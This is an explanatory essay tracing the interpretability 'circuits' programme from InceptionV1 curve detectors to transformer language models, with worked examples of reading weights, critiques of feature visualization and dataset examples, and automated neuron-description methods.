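# From InceptionV1 to transformers: what the circuits programme handed on

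## InceptionV1, transformers and the three claims of the circuits programme

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to analyse the internal parts of a trained neural network and work out how it computes its answers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The circuits programme, one line of research in this field, began at OpenAI with a series of articles about a single image classifier, InceptionV1. It continued at Anthropic with transformers, the networks behind today's language models.

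The circuits group proposed to study one network neuron by neuron, whereas most interpretability research around 2020 sought simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. Distill, the journal that published the series, noted in its introduction that InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, a large number but one "that a group effort could attack".

### A convolutional network in outline

InceptionV1, or GoogLeNet, won the image classification task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge. It takes the pixel values of a photograph and outputs a score for each of a fixed set of categories, including "fireboat", "streetcar" and about a hundred kinds of dog. The layers in between have names like mixed3b and mixed4c, and those with higher numbers are closer to the output.

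Each layer consists of neurons, and a neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed number, the weight, and adds up the products together with a constant. If the total is negative the neuron outputs zero, and otherwise it outputs the total. This cut-off at zero is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

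Suppose a neuron covers a 3×3-pixel patch of a greyscale image. Its weights are +1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and −1 down the right, and its constant is zero. On a patch with a bright left column (value 1) and a dark right column (value 0), the sum is 3 and the neuron fires. On an evenly lit patch, the two columns cancel and the sum is 0. If the dark side is on the left, the sum is −3, which the ReLU turns into 0. So this neuron detects vertical edges, but only those with the bright side on the left. Anyone who had the nine weights and knew that the inputs were pixels could work this out without running the network.

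A convolutional layer applies the same neuron, with the same weights, to every patch of its input, so one neuron yields a grid of activations, often hundreds for a single picture. Engineers call such a neuron a channel, and the figure of 10,000 counts each channel once, however many patches it covers. The connection from one channel to a channel in the next layer is also a small grid, which in a 5×5 convolution has 25 weights, one for each relative position. If the top left weight is positive, activity of the earlier neuron above and to the left of the later one raises the later neuron's total, and if the weight is negative, that activity lowers it.

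Training adjusted these weights automatically, step by step, until the network put photographs into the right categories, and what the neurons in the intermediate layers came to detect was a by-product. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), an earlier Distill article, describes early layers that detect textures and simple patterns, middle layers that detect things like eyes, leaves and water, and later layers that detect patterns close to the final categories.

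This progression makes the deeper weights harder to interpret than the nine in the example, because their inputs are no longer pixels. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Chris Olah, who led the work, compared the problem to a program whose variables have lost their definitions, with a line for "is_curve", a line for "is_dog", and question marks after each. He concluded that researchers must understand the neurons before they can understand the weights that connect them. By his count, the group understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in early vision. If early vision means the first five layers, which hold 1,056 neurons, then the group understood roughly a quarter of the neurons in the later layers.

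### The three claims

The series opened in March 2020 with the essay *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which made three claims that would have to be true for all this work to make sense.

Olah and colleagues' first claim is that features are "the fundamental unit of neural networks", that they correspond to directions, and that people can rigorously study and understand them. Their glossary defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning a single number that depends on the picture. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer. If a layer has three neurons with activations 2, 0 and 1, the direction (1, 0, 0) picks out the first neuron and gives 2, while the direction (0.5, 0, 0.5) mixes the first and third and gives 1.5. A single neuron is thus a special case of a direction, and the essay mostly discusses single neurons. Olah and colleagues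 call a feature meaningful if it genuinely responds to a property that a person could put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear, even if the response is noisy.

The wider definition was necessary because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The essay tentatively attributed this to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by spreading them over shared neurons. The wider definition also makes the claim harder to refute. A layer full of unintelligible neurons is not evidence against it as long as some directions in the layer are intelligible, and there are infinitely many directions to check.

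The claim about circuits is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand. A circuit is "a computational subgraph of a neural network", meaning a set of features and the weighted connections between them in the original network. Many of the circuits in the series have fewer than a dozen features. When the features are single neurons, the connection between two of them is just the weight between those neurons (or the small grid of weights, in a convolution). When the features are directions, the connection combines several weights. If W is the table of weights between two adjacent layers, and n₁ and n₂ are the two directions, the connection is n₁Wn₂ᵀ. For example, suppose an earlier feature lies half on one neuron and half on another, and a later neuron's weights from those two are 0.8 and 0.2. The connection from the feature to the later neuron is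 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The definition therefore still works when features don't correspond to single neurons, provided that somebody has found the directions.

The remaining claim is universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Olah and colleagues called their evidence anecdotal because it rested on a couple of low-level features they saw in several image networks.

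Olah and colleagues headed the list "Three Speculative Claims", and they did consider the claims speculative. They modelled the list on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of those survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. They thought a strong version of a belief was worth stating even at that risk. They also intended their claims partly as advice about useful ways to look at networks, which is separate from whether the claims are true.

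The programme depends on meaningful features and intelligible circuits, because without them it would have nothing to study. According to the essay, it could continue without universality, but the work would change. If the same features form in every network, researchers can hope to compile something like a periodic table of features. Otherwise, they would have to pick a few models of particular importance to society and hope that those models stop changing every year.

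Many researchers doubted even the claim about features. Sceptics argued that image networks respond mainly to texture, or that earlier reports of meaningful neurons were mistaken. Olah and colleagues thought part of the problem was that the two sides lacked the language to distinguish an object detector from a texture detector whose activity merely correlates with the object.

### A transformer in the same terms

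A transformer language model takes in text and scores every token that might come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. To write a sentence, the model's software picks a high-scoring token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) from a table learned in training. The vector at each position is the starting value of a running total called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to this total. A layer cannot overwrite what is already there, but it can cancel part of it by adding the negative of that part. At the end, another table of weights, the unembedding, converts the total into output scores, or logits. Elhage and colleagues give the vector's length as hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. They note that a model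 with no layers between embedding and unembedding could still learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but its predictions could not depend on any word before the current one.

A transformer moves information between positions with attention heads, several of which sit side by side in each attention layer. After the words "The keys on the table", for example, "are" is a better guess than "is", but the vector at "table" initially contains nothing about "keys". An attention head computes how much the position of "table" should draw on each position up to that point. If it draws heavily on "keys", it takes information from the residual stream there and adds it to the stream at "table". The head's weights are fixed after training, but the model computes a new attention pattern for each text. InceptionV1 has no comparable mechanism, and the same 25 weights connect a given pair of channels in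 the same way for every photograph.

After each attention layer comes a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, which processes every position separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses "neurons" to mean the hidden units of the MLP layers, as most work on transformers does. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function, which may be a ReLU or something more elaborate. It affects the rest of the model only by adding its activation times one fixed vector to the stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

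An MLP neuron is the closest thing in a transformer to a channel in InceptionV1. The nonlinear function is applied to each neuron separately, which gives a feature some reason to line up with one neuron rather than with an arbitrary mixture. Researchers describe such a layer as having a privileged basis. The residual stream does not have a privileged basis, because rotating its coordinates and adjusting every weight matrix to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect the 17th number in the stream to mean anything by itself.

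The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons sharing it. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that the layers in the first half of a 50-layer model contain 100 times as many neurons as there are dimensions to carry their output, and the layers in the second half contain the same number.

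Elhage and colleagues made headway with attention heads, for which they had to devise a new approach. They reported much less success with MLP layers, which hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, even though these layers resemble what the circuits group already knew. They had found few neurons that they could interpret individually.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

In 2018, Olah started trying to explain neurons in terms of their weights. *Zoom In* lists six authors, all affiliated with OpenAI. The Distill series had nine articles. It ran from March 2020 to April 2021, according to the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website of the later series.

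Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that he and Olah left OpenAI to start Anthropic, made interpretability central to the company and began to apply it to language models in 2021. The paper by Elhage and colleagues opened the new series on 22 December 2021. Distill was on hiatus by then, so the team published on its own website.

The two efforts shared fewer people than their common name suggests. Only Olah signed both *Zoom In*, which has six authors, and that first paper, which has 25, although the later paper's acknowledgements thank Gabriel Goh, Nick Cammarata and Chelsea Voss from the Distill work. Shan Carter, who also co-wrote *Zoom In*, was writing for Anthropic's interpretability team by April 2024 (*Circuits Updates*, 2024). Cammarata started a project on automated interpretability at OpenAI, which published its results in 2023, and he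 now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published from there in October 2026, he disputed the reading of InceptionV1 that he had helped to write.

### Concepts, techniques and standards of evidence

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the circuits approach "needs to be significantly rethought" for language models. How much of it survived depends on what one counts as the approach, because later researchers can adopt a programme's concepts, techniques or standards of evidence, and can adopt any of these without the others.

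The concept of a feature as a direction applies to a transformer without any change, because its definition doesn't depend on images or convolutions. This is true whether or not the concept turns out to describe transformers well. The technique of reading the grid of weights between two neurons has much stricter requirements. The neurons must be directly connected, the researcher must already know what each responds to, and each should preferably respond to one thing. A transformer can fail to meet any of these conditions and still contain features and circuits as the programme defined them in 2020.

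Olah and colleagues thought that interpretability had no agreed standard for what someone has to show before others should believe a claim about a network. They likened the field to the sciences that Thomas Kuhn described as still lacking a paradigm, in which people disagree about what to study and how to judge the results. Some of their colleagues wanted a benchmark that would score interpretability methods, and others wanted studies with human users. *Zoom In* argued instead for the standard of natural science, in which researchers make a falsifiable claim about a small part of the network and test it. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. As an example of such an intervention, Olah said in his 2020 talk that when the group removed a neuron that detects heads and necks facing right, the network misclassified animals that faced right.

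Olah and colleagues acknowledged in the essay that this rigour narrows their claims, since a statement about a circuit covers far less than a statement about the model's behaviour. They expected that, with enough effort, researchers could break claims about behaviour down into claims about circuits. In 2020 nobody had done this for a whole network, and Olah told his audience that no one understood any non-trivial network.

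## Curve detectors and the tests for what a neuron means

To persuade sceptics that neurons can have meanings, the circuits group studied ten neurons in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 that seemed to detect curves. Most researchers already accepted that early layers detect edges, but many doubted reports of neurons for ears or cars. Curves fall somewhere between the two, which made them a good test case. Olah and colleagues described each of the ten neurons as responding to curves in one orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. They gave seven arguments for this description, and Cammarata and others in the group tested it in detail, mostly on neuron 3b:379.

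The group had to do more than show that the neuron fires when a curve is present. The neuron might be responding to something that tends to accompany curves in photographs, or to both curves and something unrelated.

### The seven arguments

Feature visualization starts from random noise and computes how a small change to each pixel would change the neuron's activation. It then adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise the activation, and repeats both steps until a picture emerges. For the curve detectors, the picture is a curve. When Olah and colleagues also rewarded the procedure for producing varied pictures, they still got only curves. Everything in the picture is there because it raised the activation, so they argue that the method establishes a causal link between curves and the neuron's activation.

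In his 2020 talk, Olah used neuron 4b:409 to show how feature visualization can settle what a neuron detects. The photographs that most excite the neuron show dog heads, but a detector for snouts, or for a type of fur that grows only on heads, might pick out the same photographs. The visualization contains a snout, eyes and fur in a head-like arrangement, which counts against both alternatives.

A visualization shows only what excites the neuron most, and the neuron might respond weakly to something else. The group therefore sampled dataset examples, which are real photographs, from the whole range of activations. Neuron 3b:379 fires on about 11% of image patches, usually weakly. Clear curves in the expected orientation produced the strongest activations, while curves that were too flat or slightly turned produced weaker ones. Curves more than 45 degrees away from that orientation pushed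 the neuron's total furthest below zero.

Many of the photographs that activated 3b:379 most strongly showed clocks, so perhaps it was a clock detector. The group checked this using attribution. A neuron's total before the ReLU is a weighted sum, so they could list exactly what each earlier neuron contributed. Pictures of these contributions showed that curves were responsible for the activations.

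Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. Strong activations coincided with curves, but they were so rare that they barely showed up in a plain count. The group therefore weighted each activation by its size. For example, if a neuron fires at 1 on a hundred images and at 100 on one more, that one image supplies half of its total output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output, which is the weakest number in the group's case. The group put the rest down mainly to labelling errors and noisy images, and attribution revealed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had not marked as curves. This explanation is plausible, but the group arrived at it after seeing that the labels did not match the neuron's activations.

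Curves in photographs always appear with other things, so the group also drew synthetic curves. Some of these drawings raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, and changing their colour made little difference. The group also drew angles to test whether the neuron responded to any shape with the right slant. Angles activated it less than curves did, and the response grew as the group rounded off the corner. One weakness was that barely visible changes in a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

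For the joint tuning test, the group rotated photographs that excited one curve detector. As the photographs turned, that detector's activation gradually fell and the activation of the detector for the next orientation rose. This is evidence that the ten neurons are rotated versions of the same detector. Together they cover the full circle of orientations, apart from some gaps that neurons for double curves help to fill.

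The other three arguments concern weights. The weights leading into the curve detectors form a recognisable method of finding curves. Olah and colleagues saw no sign in them that anything other than curves makes the neurons fire, although they could not explain many of the smaller weights. The later neurons that take input from the curve detectors respond to things like circles and spirals, as expected if the earlier neurons detect curves.

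Finally, Olah built curve detectors by hand, using a small Python program to set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that these artificial neurons approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. The copy had around 50,000 parameters and handled colours and textures less well than the original. Still, it is hard to see how the group could have built it if they had misunderstood how the original worked.

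Olah and colleagues conceded that their arguments do not rule out a rare second stimulus that also activates these ten neurons. They had expected to spend a week on them but spent months. Suitable test images were much harder to draw for deeper neurons, such as dog head detectors. For those, they considered a visualization together with dataset examples "already quite a strong argument", and the arguments from weights were still easy to add.

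### Criticism of feature visualization

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, questioned how much a visualization can show, even for images. They first built a network that produced misleading visualizations. They inserted a small classifier into InceptionV1 to distinguish photographs from synthetic images, and used its output to switch between two existing neurons. The combined unit behaved like the network's feather detector on photographs but like a different detector during visualization, so its picture showed something unrelated to feathers. When they did this to the whole last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

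Another test was designed for ordinary networks such as the original InceptionV1, which nobody had tampered with. If a visualization of the "cat" output explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in the preceding layers as a photograph of a cat does. This similarity was measured in each layer on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. The score stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, then rose.

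They also proved that knowing which images excite a neuron most and least is generally not enough to predict its response to other images. This holds even for a neuron that computes a weighted sum of pixels. Suppose three pixels have positive weights. The neuron responds most when all three are bright, whether the weights are 1, 1 and 1 or 2.8, 0.1 and 0.1. But if only the first pixel is bright, the response is 1 with the first set of weights and 2.8 with the second.

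The circuits group had already answered part of this. Olah and two co-authors warned in 2017 that visualization alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding. The work on curve detectors raised the possibility that a neuron behaves differently at weaker activations, so the group sampled photographs from the whole range of activations. The test by Geirhos and colleagues also used visualizations of the last layer, whereas curve detectors are only a few layers from the pixels.

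I would not, therefore, count the result against the curve detectors, which have six other arguments behind them.

The criticism does narrow the claim about causation, because a visualization shows that a curve can make the neuron fire strongly, but not that curves are why it fires on photographs. The criticism matters more for any neuron whose interpretation rests mainly on its visualization. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore rather than confirm, and always alongside other methods.

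### From pixels to tokens

Feature visualization is poorly suited to language models because tokens, unlike pixel values, can't be adjusted in small steps. No token lies a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". Researchers can adjust the continuous embedding vectors instead, but the result usually matches no real token. In an early attempt on Google's language model BERT, replacing the adjusted vectors with the nearest real tokens could produce low activations.

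Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, used the gradient only to suggest replacements. Their method starts with eight prompts of twelve random tokens each. For every position in a prompt, the gradient gives a shortlist of 512 tokens that might raise the neuron's activation. The method creates 32 variants of each prompt by swapping one token at a time, runs the model on all of them, and keeps the best. It repeats this 300 times. Because the strongest prompts tend to be gibberish, it scores each one as

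score = activation − λ × (average surprise of the model at each token)

A larger λ puts more weight on natural text and less on strong activation. Each of the eight prompts has its own λ, so the researcher gets a range of results to compare.

In a test of this on Pythia-12B, an open language model, one neuron in layer 10 responded to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". It also responded to the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple", which a search through ordinary text would rarely turn up. But 60 runs from different starting points reached maximum activations from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run could miss the pattern. The description also held only for activations above 5, and many unrelated prompts produced weaker activations.

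A gradient predicts the effect of a tiny step, but swapping a token is a large one. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) measured how much this matters in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Among the tokens the gradient favoured, those ranked highest were hardly more likely than the rest to raise the activation, though they produced a disproportionate share of the large gains. Their method combines gradient-guided swaps with tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and it beat the method of Thompson and colleagues on 79% of 486 features. They also found that adding a penalty for unnatural text to a simpler search lowered activations without making the prompts easier to interpret.

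### Lists of top-activating text

Dataset examples transferred to language models much more easily. Researchers run a model over a large body of text and list the passages on which a neuron or feature fires most strongly. Cardoso and colleagues still call this the standard approach in 2026, partly because a single pass over the text yields examples for thousands of features.

The choice of text can mislead, however. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (2018) describes a neuron for which a corpus search found only text about horse racing, while optimised inputs showed that it also responded to motorbike racing.

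Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a more serious problem. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meanings of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with dates. Among sentences from novels, they described characters taking things out of briefcases and pockets. Each set alone would have suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings were different.

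To see how common this was, they showed two annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing whether these were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. Across four collections of text, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns. They repeated the test with random directions, which nobody had reason to think meaningful, and both annotators found patterns in 82% of the sets for those directions.

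Their explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours that share a topic, whatever the direction represents. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of the vector space, so the neighbours change with the collection.

Bolukbasi and colleagues show that a coherent list of top examples is weak evidence of meaning, since a random direction produces such a list just as readily. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of BERT's output vector for a marker at the start of each sentence, not hidden units of an MLP layer, so their result doesn't show that MLP neurons lack stable meanings.

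Researchers can also test a list of top passages by altering the text, much as the circuits group rotated photographs. The procedure in *Neuron to Graph* (2023) cuts each passage down to the part needed to activate the neuron, then swaps the important tokens for plausible substitutes and records which versions still activate it. For one neuron, the procedure produced the rule that it fires on "except" after any of a small set of other tokens.

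### Descriptions scored by prediction

Reading such lists by hand is slow, and language models have far more neurons than InceptionV1. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to automate the work. GPT-4 read passages along with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of the neuron. It then predicted the activations from the description alone, and the description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older model. Over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

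Even descriptions with high scores were often wrong about when a neuron fired. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) wrote new sentences to test 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. The neurons fired on only 64% of the examples that their descriptions covered, and the descriptions covered only half of the examples on which the neurons fired. One neuron described as responding to "days of the week" fired on a sentence with "Wednesday" but not on one with "Thursday".

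The scores didn't reflect these errors because each was calculated from only ten passages, five with the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random. If a neuron fires only on "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as detecting "2000 and 2001", the mistake lowers the score only if "2001" appears in one of the random passages, which is unlikely.

Later systems look for such mistakes deliberately. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, had GPT-5 propose four descriptions of a feature, write new text to test each one, and use the resulting activations to accept, reject or revise the description. The features came from sparse autoencoders and similar networks, which rewrite a layer's activations in terms of many learned directions. The public database Neuronpedia described one feature as detecting English contractions with "n't". GPT-5 tried "won't" and "don't", got no activation, and narrowed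 the description to "can't".

They tested ten features in each of four layers in three models. The improvement was largest when they used the descriptions to write new text that should activate the feature. In layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy on this test rose from 0.12 with Neuronpedia's descriptions to 0.67 with the new ones. In the same layer of Qwen3-4b, it reached only 0.28. Accuracy at predicting activations on existing text improved much less, and in one layer not at all. Ordinary text seldom contains cases that show a description is too broad, which is also why the circuits group had to draw its own curves.

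Other systems change the form of the description. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits a description into several independent conditions, which suits polysemantic neurons better than one summary. *ADAG* (2026) adds a separate description of the tokens that a neuron makes more or less likely. OpenAI had acknowledged in 2023 that a description of a neuron's inputs leaves out its effects. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops might prompt a capital letter or help to count sentences.

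### Changing a neuron's activation

The circuits group looked at the weights leading from the curve detectors to later neurons to find out what the detectors were for. In a language model, researchers more often change a unit's activation and observe the output. Olah had already done this in InceptionV1 by removing a detector for right-facing heads. Researchers can also increase a unit's activation, as Anthropic later did with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge.

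Huang and colleagues used a more precise intervention to test GPT-4's descriptions of neurons. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The year after 2000 is", which it completes correctly. While the model processed one prompt, they replaced a neuron's activation with the value it takes on a prompt about a different year. If the model relies on that neuron to represent the year, its answer should change to match the other prompt. They found little or no such effect, even for neurons whose descriptions had scored highly.

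A neuron's activity can therefore correlate with a concept even if the model doesn't depend on that neuron for the concept. But the negative result could also be due to redundancy. If many neurons carry the same information, changing one of them may have no visible effect even when its description is correct. Huang and colleagues thought the important structure was probably spread across neurons, which would make single neurons the wrong unit to test.

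## The curve circuit and how convolutional weights were read

Three of the seven arguments for the curve detectors came from weights. Researchers had long looked at the weights in a network's first layer, because the inputs there are pixels and the weights make a small picture when displayed as colours, but they seldom looked at the weights in later layers. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues wrote in *Visualizing Weights* (2021) that, to their knowledge, nobody before the circuits project had matched the weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms.

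### Naming the neurons at each end

The grid of weights between two channels means little on its own, because it doesn't reveal what either channel detects.

Olah had compared neurons to variables that have lost their definitions, and Voss and colleagues used feature visualizations to label them. In their diagrams, each grid of weights sits between visualizations of the earlier and later neurons it connects. Software can produce these pictures automatically for every neuron, and a picture of a dog's head is easier to remember than a label like "4b:409".

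The name given to a neuron can be wrong. In his recorded talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said that the visualizations are only variable names, whereas the weights are the code. Anyone who doubts a name can examine the weights leading into that neuron, then the weights leading into its inputs, and so on back to the pixels. This is slow, but it offers some protection against the misleading visualizations that Geirhos and colleagues constructed, because someone misled about a neuron's name could still read the weights that determine its behaviour.

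In one of Olah's examples, a grid of weights connects a detector for right-facing dog heads to a later detector for a head with a neck. The positive weights are on the right side of the grid, where a right-facing dog's head should be relative to its neck. Without knowing what the two detectors respond to, a reader would see only a patch of positive numbers on one side of the grid.

### From edges to curves

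The curve detectors are in the fifth layer of InceptionV1, mixed3b. *Curve Circuits* explains how the network builds them from pixels. The earliest neurons detect edges at particular angles. Later neurons combine these into rough lines, then into cleaner lines and small curves, and finally into the curve detectors. At each stage, the positive weights lie along the shape that the later neuron detects. For example, a line detector has positive weights from edge detectors of the same angle placed end to end.

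*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes curve neurons in four consecutive layers of InceptionV1. In conv2d2, the network's third layer, some neurons respond to several nested curves of increasing radius, and others respond to an edge with short lines sticking out of it. Neurons in the next layer, mixed3a, resemble the curve detectors in mixed3b but are less selective. In mixed4a, the layer after mixed3b, many of the curve neurons are specialised for particular objects. Photographs show that neuron 4a:406, for example, responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, although it seems at first to be a curve detector with odd secondary responses.

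In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues used the step from mixed3a to mixed3b to show how to read an algorithm from weights. A 5×5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector to each full one. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the grid contains a curve of positive weights surrounded by small negative or zero weights. The full detector is therefore excited by small curves of the right orientation at successive points along a larger curve. When the two have opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative.

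The numbers in the grids below are invented for illustration. The later neuron detects a wide arch (∩). Its inputs are two early neurons, one that detects small arches and one that detects small cups (∪).

```
From the early arch detector       From the early cup detector

 0     0     0     0     0          0     0     0     0     0
 0     1     1     1     0          0    -1    -1    -1     0
 1   -0.2  -0.2  -0.2    1         -1     0     0     0    -1
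 0     0     0     0     0          0     0     0     0     0
 0     0     0     0     0          0     0     0     0     0
```

Suppose a wide arch appears exactly where the weights are 1, and the early arch detector outputs 1 at each of those five positions. The later neuron's total is 5. A shorter arc that covers only the three middle positions gives 3. If the wide arch is one row lower, it falls on three weights of −0.2 and two of 0, so the total is −0.6, which the ReLU turns into 0. The convolution still detects this lower arch because it also applies the same neuron one row further down.

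The negative grid matters because the early detectors are imperfect. According to *Curve Detectors*, those in mixed3a also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, while those in mixed3b do not. The group called these weak responses echoes. Suppose an echo is 0.2, and a wide cup touches the three middle positions of the arch with its lowest part. The early arch detector outputs 0.2 at each of the three, adding 0.6 to the total, so with the left grid alone the later neuron would respond faintly to the cup. But the early cup detector outputs 1 at the same positions, which subtracts 3. The total is then −2.4, and the neuron does not respond. The correct arch still gives a strong response, since the cup detector's echoes reduce its total only from 5 to 4.

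Inhibition of this kind could explain why the echoes are gone by mixed3b. It also fits the group's earlier measurements on photographs, in which curves of opposing orientation pushed the pre-ReLU activation of neuron 3b:379 furthest below zero.

When the two detectors' orientations were close but not identical, Olah and colleagues also found that, in many pairs, the positive weights were stronger on the side of the curve that the early detector matched better. For example, the left end of an arch slopes differently from the right end, so an early detector turned slightly anticlockwise matches the left end better.

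### Multiplying out the bottleneck

Curve detectors belong to a branch of InceptionV1 in which a 1×1 convolution first compresses the previous layer's channels into a much smaller number, called a bottleneck. The 5×5 convolution takes only these few channels as input, which reduces the computation it needs. Because the bottleneck channels compress so much information, they are often polysemantic. Voss and colleagues found it more helpful to skip them, so the 5×5 grids that the group displayed are not stored in the network.

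To do so, they multiplied the weights on either side of the bottleneck. If *a* is an earlier neuron, *b* is a later one and *k* runs over the bottleneck channels, then

expanded weight from *a* to *b* at a given offset = Σₖ (weight from *a* to *k*) × (weight from *k* to *b* at that offset)

This calculation would be exact without the bottleneck's ReLU, which it ignores. For example, suppose one bottleneck channel has a weight of +1 from the early arch detector and −1 from the early cup detector, and the later neuron has a weight of 0.8 from that channel. The expanded weights are +0.8 for arches and −0.8 for cups. If only a cup is present, the channel's total is −1, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the later neuron receives nothing, although the expanded weight implies an input of −0.8. For a cup to inhibit the later neuron, the network would need another bottleneck channel that fires on cups and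 has a negative weight to that neuron.

The attribution method the group used on photographs relies on the same approximation. *Curve Detectors* treats the neuron's total as a linear function of the activations in mixed3a, which would be exact only if the bottleneck had no ReLU.

Voss and colleagues also used expanded weights to skip whole layers. They calculated these as gradients through the network, after removing each nonlinear operation or replacing it with the closest linear one. For example, neuron 208 in mixed3b detects a black and white centre. Its direct inputs each detect black and white on one side and colour on the other, which makes the overall pattern hard to see. The expanded weights from one layer further back show that these inputs combine to detect an absence of colour in the centre.

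The method fails when the nonlinearity it skips is essential. Neuron 345 in mixed3b responds to the boundaries of objects, using detectors for a change from fine texture to smooth texture and detectors for the reverse. A neuron two layers back that detects fine texture on the left might excite the fine-to-smooth detector with a weight of +1 and inhibit the smooth-to-fine detector with a weight of −1. If the boundary neuron has a weight of +1 from both detectors, the expanded weight is 1 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 0, which suggests no connection. But with the ReLU in place, fine texture on the left makes the fine-to-smooth detector output 1 and the smooth-to-fine detector output 0, so the boundary neuron receives 1.

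Voss and colleagues suggested remedies for cases like this, such as calculating the gradient on a particular photograph or finding the largest gradient that any input can produce between two neurons, but left them for a future article. So reading weights without reference to any input was most reliable over one step, or over a step with a single bottleneck in the middle.

### The handwritten replacement

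The group's most demanding test was Olah's handwritten version of the curve circuit. They called it a clean-room reimplementation, after the software practice of rewriting a program from a description of what it does instead of copying its code.

*Curve Circuits* reports an approximate match between both versions when they are shown the same drawings of curves. In a 2021 interview with the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah called writing weights by hand "a very high standard for understanding systems".

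The result shows that the algorithm the group described is enough to detect curves, but not that their account is complete. The copy handled colours and textures less well, so the original's weights must do something that the program left out. Drawings on a plain background are also the easiest case for a circuit that has learned only about shape.

The other limitation is size. Olah said in the same interview that this circuit, with its 50,000 or so parameters, was probably the largest that anyone had carefully understood, while the largest language models of the time had hundreds of billions. He thought this gap was the main drawback of the approach, but he was optimistic about closing it, partly because patterns recur across circuits, which can reduce the work by an order of magnitude.

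### Equivariance

Olah and colleagues called these recurring patterns circuit motifs, a term they took from systems biology. Understanding a motif in one place makes it easier to understand wherever it appears again. *Zoom In* lists three motifs: equivariance, unioning over cases, and superposition, which it illustrates with a car detector. The group suspected that motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits.

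Equivariance means that changing the input in some way has the same effect as rearranging the neurons. If *g* is a rotation and *f(x)* is the list of curve detector activations for an image *x*, then

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

On the left side of the equation, *g* rotates the image, and on the right side, it moves each activation to the detector for the next orientation. The group had shown by rotating photographs that the ten curve detectors approximately satisfy this equation.

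Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, argued that this behaviour reflects a symmetry in the weights. If *T* turns both neurons by the same angle, the connection stays the same except that its grid turns too:

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

In the invented example, rotating the arch grid by 90 degrees gives the weights connecting an early detector for right-bulging curves to the corresponding full detector. With ten orientations in each layer, there would be 100 grids, or 2,500 weights. If only the difference between the two orientations matters, ten of those grids, or 250 weights, determine the rest. This also helps explain how a small program could fill in so many weights.

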